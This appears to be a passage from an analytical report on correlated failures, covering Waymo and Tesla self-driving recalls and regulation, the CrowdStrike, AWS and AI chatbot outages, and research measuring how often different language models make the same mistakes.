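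Of the 24 incidents, 15 happened on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. A shared fault produces clusters like these because when one car misreads a row of cones, the next car to arrive is likely to misread it in the same way.

The June filing contains little that would help outsiders judge the remedy. According to the filing, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The field for the cause of the defect is empty in both the version that NHTSA received on June 17 and the amended version of July 2. The amended version does list the software changes, including slower driving when the car detects that it may be among roadworks.

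Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who had criticised Tesla's Autopilot remedy, was already worried in June. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he asked why Waymo hadn't treated its early fixes as recalls from the start, and whether there were others that nobody outside the company knew about. This is a fair objection to the speed of over-the-air repairs, because a company that can change its cars overnight can try one fix after another, and the regulator may hear about them only when one fails in public.

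Waymo had used the same approach with flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Waymo had no finished remedy when it filed that recall in May, but NHTSA wrote that the company had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps for every affected car by April 20. Restricting where cars go is a sensible stopgap, but it works only if the operator predicts where the water will be. In November, several Waymos still got stuck in flooded San Francisco streets.

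### Who stopped the cars, and when

California's order of November 11 took effect immediately. The Department of Motor Vehicles found that the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo can't resume driverless freeway service until it shows the department that it has fixed the problem. Its evidence must cover emergency vehicles as well as construction zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo may continue testing with a trained specialist in the car.

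After one state restricted Waymo's permit, the company extended the pause to its other markets, and every driverless Waymo in the United States stopped using freeways. This was a remarkable result for a regulator, though it depended on the company's cooperation as well as the state's power. Waymo had good reasons to cooperate, since the fault was in software that all its cars used, and continuing to drive on freeways in Phoenix would have looked reckless.

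California's order came 41 days after the first new incident on October 1, so the response wasn't quick by that measure. Waymo could have stopped its freeway rides at any time in that period, as it did in May the day after seven cars entered closed lanes, but it continued them through eight incidents and an update. Paoletto reports that the public didn't learn of the order until November 17, so outsiders couldn't press for an earlier stop, or discuss the restriction during its first six days.

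An operator may also refuse to stop. In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo about its cars passing stopped school buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 documented incidents and the district's request that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Topka asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo did not take its cars off the road at those times. The district had independent evidence from cameras on its own buses, but it had no permit to suspend. California had one, which seems to be the main reason the outcome there was different.

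Waymo completed the update for one of the two November recalls before filing it. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic and then something blocked the car's view of the officer. Waymo finished the update on November 6, according to Claims Journal. The freeway recall still had no final fix at the end of November. Rivers explains that Waymo has so far kept the cars off freeways, which protects construction workers but doesn't fix the fault.

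Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, suggests why the problem may be hard to fix. In a "traffic break", a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back so that workers can clear the road ahead. Hogan was confused when he first met one, but it seemed obvious to him that he shouldn't overtake the police car. A Waymo, however, tried to overtake. Hogan argues that driving depends on countless social signals of this kind, and he expects Waymo to learn them one recall at a time. If he is right, every car will misread a given signal until a recall fixes it.

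### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of all 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws with the software on, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had run red lights, and others had turned into the path of oncoming traffic or gone straight from a turn-only lane. In six of the reports, a car had run a red light and then crashed. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Maryland, and Tesla told the agency that it had since dealt with the problem there.

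By December 2025 NHTSA knew of at least 80 violations. It sent Tesla a long list of questions, due in January. Tesla asked for more time, saying its employees needed four weeks to review 8,313 records by hand at about 300 a day. NHTSA extended the deadline to late February. As of early December 2026, 14 months after opening the case, the agency does not appear to have closed it or obtained a recall, and owners can still use the software.

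NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's cars around school buses in the same month as the Tesla case. By December 10, less than two months later, Waymo had updated its cars and filed a recall. The fix clearly came faster for the fleet, but it's less clear that the results were better, since NHTSA is now examining whether Waymo's remedy worked.

Part of the gap comes from what NHTSA asked about in each case. The Waymo case concerned one kind of mistake around school buses, but the agency asked for every allegation the company knew of, including cases in which a bus was only preparing to let children on or off. The Tesla case covered many kinds of mistakes, and for each one the agency had to consider what the driver was doing and whether the driver had time to react. Tesla can also blame a driver who admits to looking at a phone, and Waymo has no equivalent argument.

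Tesla could technically have acted as fast as Waymo did. It had shown this in October 2021, when a new test version of Full Self-Driving caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla released the software on a Saturday, heard from drivers on Sunday, began returning cars to the old version within hours and sent out a corrected one on Monday. By Friday, more than 99.8% of the 11,704 affected cars, all owned by customers, had the corrected version. A few months later, after talks with NHTSA, Tesla removed a feature that had let nearly 54,000 cars roll slowly through stop signs.

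These cases were easy, though, because drivers noticed the first fault immediately and Tesla could fix the second by removing a feature. A harder case came in February 2023, when Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because Full Self-Driving could break traffic laws at intersections, for example by going straight ahead from a turning lane. Until the fix was ready, Tesla stopped giving the software to new customers but let existing ones keep using it. The recall reached the cars, but the 2025 investigation includes cars that did the same thing, so the problem continued after a recall in private cars too.

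Waymo and Tesla have similar powers over their cars but face different pressures to use them. Waymo needs California's permission to carry passengers without a driver, and the state can restrict that permission as soon as it sees a hazard. A Tesla owner who supervises the Full Self-Driving software needs only a driving licence. To force a recall of that software, NHTSA would have to show a defect and be ready to defend the finding in court.

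California was able to act against Tesla over its marketing. In 2022, the Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and threatened its licences to make and sell cars. An administrative judge sided with the department in late 2025, and Tesla changed its marketing in early 2026. The process took more than three years and did not affect how the software drove.

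Switching off Full Self-Driving would strand fewer people than grounding a robotaxi fleet, because every owner would still have a car they could drive. But the regulator would face many angry customers, some of whom paid thousands of dollars for the feature. This supports Smith and Wansley's view that burdens on car owners are politically harder to impose. It could also be that NHTSA has been slow because the case is complicated and Tesla is a powerful company, and one pair of investigations isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

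Neither arrangement protected people from a shared fault. All 4,488 Waymos had the freeway problem, and any weakness in Full Self-Driving can reach far more cars, though drivers will catch some of its mistakes. A driverless fleet as large as Tesla's customer base would be worse than either if its operator were as slow to stop as Waymo was in October. Waymo's advantage so far comes partly from having a small fleet. The company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a headline on Hogan's page.

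### The Cybercab audit

Tesla now runs a fleet as well. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000.

American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets the federal safety standards. They don't need the government's approval before they sell it, but the regulator can check afterwards. Many of those standards were written when every car had a driver. The brake standard, for instance, calls for a foot pedal. A company with an unusual vehicle can ask for an exemption, which limits how many it may build, or it can argue that a particular standard doesn't apply to a car without a driver.

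Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it. NHTSA is auditing how the company reached that conclusion, what technical data it used, and how far it relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. This is a basic question about the rules for a whole class of vehicle, and NHTSA can ask it while Tesla owns nearly all the vehicles concerned and can park them if it turns out to be wrong.

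Regulators can be slow to resolve questions about even a small fleet. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also certified a vehicle without manual controls, and NHTSA began to question that certification in 2023. The agency didn't resolve the matter until August 2025, when it granted an exemption for demonstration rides and required Zoox to stop claiming that its vehicles met all the standards. Zoox had only a few dozen vehicles on the road, so the delay did little harm. Tesla has told the agency that it plans to add vehicles and cities gradually, and the audit itself doesn't prevent this.

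The audit is also limited to the vehicle's equipment and Tesla's reasoning about the standards. No federal standard specifies how well driving software must drive, so a Cybercab could pass the audit and still enter a closed freeway lane. To oversee how the software drives, regulators depend on the defect investigations and state permits they used with Waymo.

Still, the timing is about as good as a regulator can hope for when manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the company will also sell Cybercabs to individuals. If NHTSA rejects the certification before those sales begin, Tesla will have to deal with about 1,000 vehicles, all of which it owns. Once customers own Cybercabs, someone will have to work out how to add steering wheels to their cars, or buy the cars back.

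## Case reports: failures that stopped many users at once

Faults in Waymo's driving software caused the freeway and school-bus incidents, but one of the company's worst days began with a fire at an electricity substation.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car would first ask a remote worker to confirm what to do.

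Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in place, some in the middle of intersections. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure exceeds the whole local fleet, so it probably counts stops rather than separate cars. The Voice of San Francisco wrote of "almost 1,600 stoppages". According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a car counted as stalled if it was stuck for two minutes or more.

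At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Requesting confirmation is sensible for a single car because it takes little time and might prevent a crash. Waymo introduced the check when its service was new, and it had worked in smaller outages. But all the cars depend on the same group of people to answer their requests.

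A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this can go wrong. Suppose that where traffic signals are out, a car drives for an average of 15 minutes before it needs an answer from a person. Each answer takes half a minute, so 20 people can give 40 answers a minute.

| Cars among dark signals | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 minutes | 3 |
| 500 | 0.5 minutes | 16 |
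| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 2,000 | 35 minutes | 1,400 |

The staff reach their limit at 620 cars. They can give 40 answers a minute, and each answer lets a car drive for 15 minutes, so they can keep 600 cars moving. Every car beyond the limit adds to the number stopped in the street. A manager who had seen the system run smoothly with 500 cars would have had little reason to expect trouble with 1,000.

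The real queue may have been worse. Bryant Walker Smith, Wansley's co-author on robotaxis, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral. He wrote most of the comment before Waymo explained what had happened. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as an independent unit. If the car at the front of a jam is 300th in the queue, the cars behind it can't move even after they get their answers.

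Philip Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars, because Waymo couldn't help so many of them at once. If he is right, a regulator could not have found the problem by testing one car, even at a hundred dark signals. The regulator would have had to test the whole operation, including the staff and the phone line. Smith and Wansley had proposed emergency simulations of this kind two months before the blackout.

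Koopman also thought that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars had trouble. Mass Transit (2026) reported that at 5:46 pm, more than four and a half hours after the outage began, San Francisco's mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

Waymo then updated the whole fleet to give cars information about regional power outages and let them cross dark signals "more decisively". This should reduce requests during a blackout, but an earthquake could fill the same queue for other reasons. Limiting how many cars may enter an affected area when the queue grows would help in either case. Waymo told city officials in March 2026 that it had also improved staffing for major incidents. It wouldn't tell them how many people it had added, or how long its stalled cars had blocked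 traffic on the day of the blackout.

Elon Musk said Tesla's robotaxis in the city were unaffected. They had human drivers on board, so the comparison suggests the weak point was dependence on remote staff, not fleet ownership itself. Privately owned driverless cars could have the same weakness if they rely on a company for remote assistance, as Truslow and Higgins expect.

### The CrowdStrike update

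Waymo used a central update to address the problem, although a different central update had caused one of the largest computer failures in history seventeen months earlier.

CrowdStrike sells organisations security software that runs on each of their computers and watches for attacks. The company regularly sends the software small files describing new attack methods. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then the file had crashed more than 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

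CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a feature the company had introduced that February. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. The July file required a specific value, and when the software tried to read a 21st input, it reached past the end of the list into other memory and crashed. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike checked files before release, but the program it used was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

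The computers belonged to many separate organisations, including airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Yet Microsoft estimated that the failure had hit less than 1% of all Windows machines. Each organisation decided almost everything else about its own computers, but they had all given one supplier the ability to change all those computers at once.

Delaying updates did not protect customers from this. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the files about new attacks, which went to everyone at once. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were not affected.

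Recovery took far longer than withdrawing the file. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Ten days later, on July 29, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Over-the-air repairs have worked well for cars, but a faulty remote update can disable machines in a way that the provider can't repair remotely.

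If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million, because the crashes came so quickly that even a short trial would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike has since adopted this kind of staged release for these files and given customers more control over when they arrive. Most customers now get protection from a new attack a little later, but a trial of an hour or two adds very little risk compared with the 59 days that WannaCry's victims had gone without installing a fix.

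Staged releases don't catch every fault. Over several weeks, Microsoft installed an update in stages on the servers that connect people to Microsoft 365, its email and office software. The update then ran for more than three months without trouble. On November 12, 2026, it caused an outage that lasted about 24 hours and, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), hit 74 countries. *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the fault appeared only under heavy load, when nearly 14% of server capacity was out of service and extra traffic had arrived from another Microsoft system. As servers froze, automatic controls sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding.

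### Amazon's missing address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in unusual detail a failure in its northern Virginia region that began late on October 19, 2025, and lasted about 14 and a half hours.

It started with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Programs find the database by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. One Amazon program writes plans for which addresses the directory should list, and three independent copies of another program carry them out, so that the system can survive the loss of a copy. That night, two of the copies interfered with each other:

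1. One copy was running unusually slowly and was still working through an old plan.
2. Another copy finished applying a newer plan and began to delete outdated ones.
3. The slow copy replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was current, but only before it started.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the database no longer had an address.

Amazon had built three copies to make the system more reliable, but all three wrote to the same record. When that record ended up empty, the automation couldn't repair it, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

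The failure spread to companies that may never have chosen to use DynamoDB, because they used other Amazon services that depended on it. Snapchat, the game platform Roblox and Lloyds Bank had problems. Customers of Amazon's data-analysis service in every region temporarily lost one way of logging in to run queries, because the service checked their identities through Virginia. For nearly three hours, customers also couldn't open a support case online. Amazon had moved its support site to another region as planned, but a faulty response from another system locked out legitimate users.

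Engineers restored the address by 2:25 am, after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but most of the outage was still to come. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to all of those at once. There were so many that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. The engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted the machines managing the queue, but by then other systems also had backlogs.

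In the hypothetical Waymo example, the staff keep giving 40 useful answers a minute however long the queue gets. Amazon's system did worse because it was processing work that expired before it could finish. In both cases, a system that can recover from a few failures may be unable to recover from thousands at once, even after someone has fixed the original cause.

AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also planned to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to limit how much capacity its automatic health checks can remove at once. Rented servers that were already running stayed up, and customers that kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies, although they lagged behind the originals. But keeping copies costs money every month, and a customer may not know which of its suppliers depend on Virginia.

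### Outages of AI services

Hosted AI models fail in similar ways. On July 23, 2026, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex got errors over nearly seven hours. A network infrastructure supplier was doing routine maintenance, and the supplier's system mistakenly extended the work to additional equipment, which cut routes that OpenAI's traffic needed. After the supplier undid the change, its automatic protection against traffic-flooding attacks began to drop traffic in other regions, causing a second round of errors.

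OpenAI's users depended on one provider, which in turn depended on a supplier they couldn't see. The outage wouldn't have affected someone running an open-weight model on a home computer. That independence is an advantage of the individual path, but it also causes the path's main disadvantage, which is that a copy keeps working even when the developer wants to withdraw it.

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether several providers have failed for the same reason. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages within a few hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to other companies that used the centre. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping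 Service Outages* found no evidence of a common cause and said the timing could be a coincidence.

The overlap between the outages is not enough to count this as a shared failure. But a business that planned to switch from one chatbot to another in an emergency had much the same problem whether or not the failure was shared. If two of the services did share a supplier, their customers had no public list where they could look it up.

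### What official bodies infer for AI

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that relies on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI could create such points. Its 2025 edition said that no established method existed for modelling them. The September outages suggest that this is partly because companies don't publish most of the information needed to predict how far a failure would spread, namely which organisations rely on which models and which models rely on which suppliers.

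Financial regulators have thought most about this risk, since they already watch for failures that spread between banks. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if financial firms relied on a few AI suppliers, a disruption at one of them could threaten the whole system, especially if firms couldn't switch quickly. In a 2024 survey of firms by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the three most commonly named suppliers of AI models received 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022. These figures count mentions, not how much a firm would lose without the supplier. In January 2026 a committee of MPs urged both regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. Britain also has a regime for overseeing suppliers that its financial system can't do without.

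In December 2025 the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published an analysis of AI that distinguishes two dangers. The first is that a dominant supplier could fail, leaving many banks without a service they can't easily replace. The second is that banks using similar models may misjudge the same risk or sell the same assets at the same time, even when every system is working as designed. The analysis proposes stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, and adjustments to the capital and cash that banks must hold.

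A second supplier would protect a bank against an outage if the two suppliers don't depend on the same infrastructure, but it wouldn't prevent similar judgments if both suppliers' models make the same mistakes. The cases from Waymo, CrowdStrike and Amazon support the warning about outages much better than the warning about judgments, because all of them involved systems that visibly stopped and none involved AI models giving many people the same bad advice.

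These cases also don't show how likely an AI outage is to become a disaster. The official warnings rest mainly on comparisons with other infrastructure, which seems fair because OpenAI's outage closely resembled an ordinary network failure. The warnings matter more if people come to rely on AI for urgent tasks. A student who loses a chatbot for seven hours can write the essay the next day, but the same outage could endanger patients at a hospital that has replaced its night-time triage staff with AI.

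### Harm that gets no report

If a million people lose a day's work on the same Friday, the company responsible will probably have to explain itself in public. The same loss could be spread over a year, with 4,000 people losing a day's work on each of 250 working days. Most of them would just restart their computers and complain to a colleague, and nobody would write a technical account of the failures.

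Before California approved Waymo's commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023, city officials had flagged dozens of cases in which robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic. But it took a blackout with more than 1,500 stalls to prompt a count and a hearing about it. A collection of case reports will therefore tend to make fleets and central providers look worse than scattered users, whose failures rarely happen together.

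The companies involved also write most of the technical accounts and choose what to include. In its preliminary report on its November outage, Microsoft attributed the missing server capacity to "an unrelated issue from the previous day". In the final report four days later, Microsoft (2026) attributed it to planned maintenance. The two explanations may be compatible, but the second makes the outage sound more like something Microsoft could have avoided by scheduling the work differently.

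There is also no comparable account of the failures that didn't happen. Before the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike had sent out four files that used the same flawed feature, and all of them worked. If the company had noticed the mismatch in June, it would have corrected a line of code and the public would never have heard of it. Nobody can work out how risky central updates are from the disasters without knowing how often companies catch such faults in time.

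The bias doesn't always work against central systems, though. A shared hiring algorithm like the one in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model can do harm gradually, without stopping any service, and each person it wrongly rejects may conclude that someone else was better qualified.

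## Experiments: do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Having several operators protects people from shared bad advice only if the operators' AI models make different mistakes. Researchers can test whether they do by asking many models the same questions and comparing the wrong answers.

### Two models that are each 90% accurate

Suppose a bank asks two AI models the same yes-or-no question about every loan, and a person reviews the case whenever the answers differ. Each model is right 90% of the time. The danger is that both models are wrong about the same loan, because their answers then match and nobody reviews it.

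If the errors are independent, both models are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they overlap, the answer depends on the correlation between them, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same loans. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.56 for three leading models. With that figure, the chance that both are wrong is:

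0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 6%

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| They disagree, so a person looks | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |

The second model still helps, since one model alone would be wrong in 10% of cases. But when the first model makes a mistake, the second catches it only 40% of the time instead of 90%. The bank may not notice the problem, because the models disagree less often and so look more reliable.

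### How often models share a wrong answer

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. (Guessing is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.)

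Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM, after allowing for other characteristics such as accuracy. On HELM, accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' statistical model implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share a wrong answer about 74% of the time.

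In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost no protection from these errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Their score takes the agreement between two models, subtracts what their accuracy alone would produce, and divides by the most that could have been left over:

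(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The bank's two models would agree on 82% of loans if their errors were independent (81% both right and 1% both wrong). With the overlapping errors they agree on about 92%, so the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than expected from their accuracy. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gave to every option.

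Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models.

They also tested what happens when one model grades another's work, a practice increasingly common among developers. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This is probably at least partly because a judge that shares a model's mistaken belief will mark the mistake as correct. A regulator who used one AI model to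 audit another would therefore need to check the auditor against answers that people had verified.

### Tests of 2026 models

The models in those two studies are now old. Hossain and colleagues used newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and asked each to pick the better of two responses. They compared the picks with trusted labels on 400 pairs. The last column of the table gives the number of independent judges that would supply as much statistical information as each group.

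| Judges | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 88.2% | 1.6 |
| All six of these | 89% | 90.0% | 1.9 |
| The six plus five small open-weight models | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 |

If the GPT, Claude and Grok models had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, so voting removed only a small part of the errors. On 300 pairs from a safety-training dataset, the vote was right 68% of the time, less often than the average single judge (71%).

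Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. The small open-weight models' errors were much less correlated with those of the leading models, at 0.07, and adding the small models improved the vote of the six even though they were much less accurate. But the three best models did better still without them.

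*FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. These two models each misclassified 35 passages, and 27 of those were the same. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models, so at least one model was nearly always right, but an overseer would still have to work out which one to believe.

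In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). The best single model missed about 54, so choosing the right model for each problem could have avoided about 37 of its errors. But when Chen tested automatic ways of choosing which model to trust, using fewer models and easier questions, they achieved almost none of the possible improvement.

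Correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of the problems. Such predictions can be wrong because pairwise correlations don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models each miss 10 questions out of 100, and every pair has two misses in common. If every pair shares the same two, all three models miss both questions. If each pair shares a different two, the three models never all miss the same question, even though the pairwise correlations are the same as in the first case.

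The form of the question also matters. Chen put 79 science questions to a group of models, first as multiple choice and then without the options. In the multiple-choice version, at least one model was right every time. Without the options, every model failed on 10 of the 79. When many models choose among a few options, one of them may be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can understate how often everyone fails. (Five AI judges graded the free answers, so some of these shared failures could be shared mistakes by the judges.)

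### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Models might fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose 20% of the bank's loans are difficult. Each model gets every easy loan right and has an independent 50% chance of getting each difficult one right. Each model is then 90% accurate, but both are wrong on 5% of loans (20% × 0.5 × 0.5), nearly as many as with the correlation of 0.56.

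Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raised this objection to both the Kim and Goel studies in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also co-authored the Kim study, and Raghavan developed the hiring model with Kleinberg. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess similarity on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Some excess similarity remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and it seemed to be related to the models' developer or family.

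However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that nearly every model missed counted as hard, even if the models missed it because of a shared blind spot. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared independent. The similarity between them showed up only when the analysis included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether HELM's models were independent or so alike that the method couldn't detect the similarity.

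Two other findings suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the small open-weight models instead, the correlation among the leading models barely changed, though different questions may be hard for weak and strong models. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, easily labelled photographs of facial expressions that three commercial systems had all misread.

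The bank loses the same money whichever explanation is right, but a regulator needs to know which one is. Requiring more variety would help against blind spots that come from shared training but not against questions that are hard for every model. There is some evidence that shared training is a cause. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably produced more uniform outcomes, while the results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed.

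Growing similarity between models isn't necessarily a reason to prefer weaker ones. Two identical models that are each 99% accurate fail together 1% of the time, the same rate as two independent models that are each 90% accurate, and each makes only a tenth as many mistakes. But because the best chatbots are growing more similar, a million people using them may all get much the same errors, even if they choose different chatbots.

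People make shared mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The true gap may be smaller, because the human range comes from other research and an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. When Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did.

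These percentages cannot be applied directly to a hospital or a bank, where staff may check the answers and the cases differ from exam questions. Error correlations also do not measure the risk of shared outages or security flaws. Two models that rarely make the same mistakes may still run in the same data centre, and an attacker might find one trick that gets past the safeguards of both.

### People whom every system rejects

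Toups and colleagues illustrate why overlapping errors matter to the people they affect. In their example, three hiring companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job. If each company rejects a different two, every candidate still has a chance somewhere, even though the companies' error rates are the same.

Their own data, from 2020 to 2022, came from commercial systems that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, the best of three systems failed on 21.7% of recordings, and all three failed on 12.9%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on only 2.7%. Improvements to a system mostly helped people whom another system already served. Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 of its errors on one dataset, and none were cases that both rival systems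 had also got wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models. Twenty firms each used a different model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random and 75% if all the firms had used the same model. Some of the excluded 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

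In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) traced part of this problem to the later stage of training, when developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. They had ten open-weight models choose between pairs of invented applicants. The raw versions all rejected the same applicant in 5.6% of cases, and the finished versions did so in 17.3%. The finished models were better at recognising relevant skills, which gave them a good reason to agree. But they also chose older applicants less often than the raw versions. The share of applicants rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, depending on the applicant's race, sex and age.

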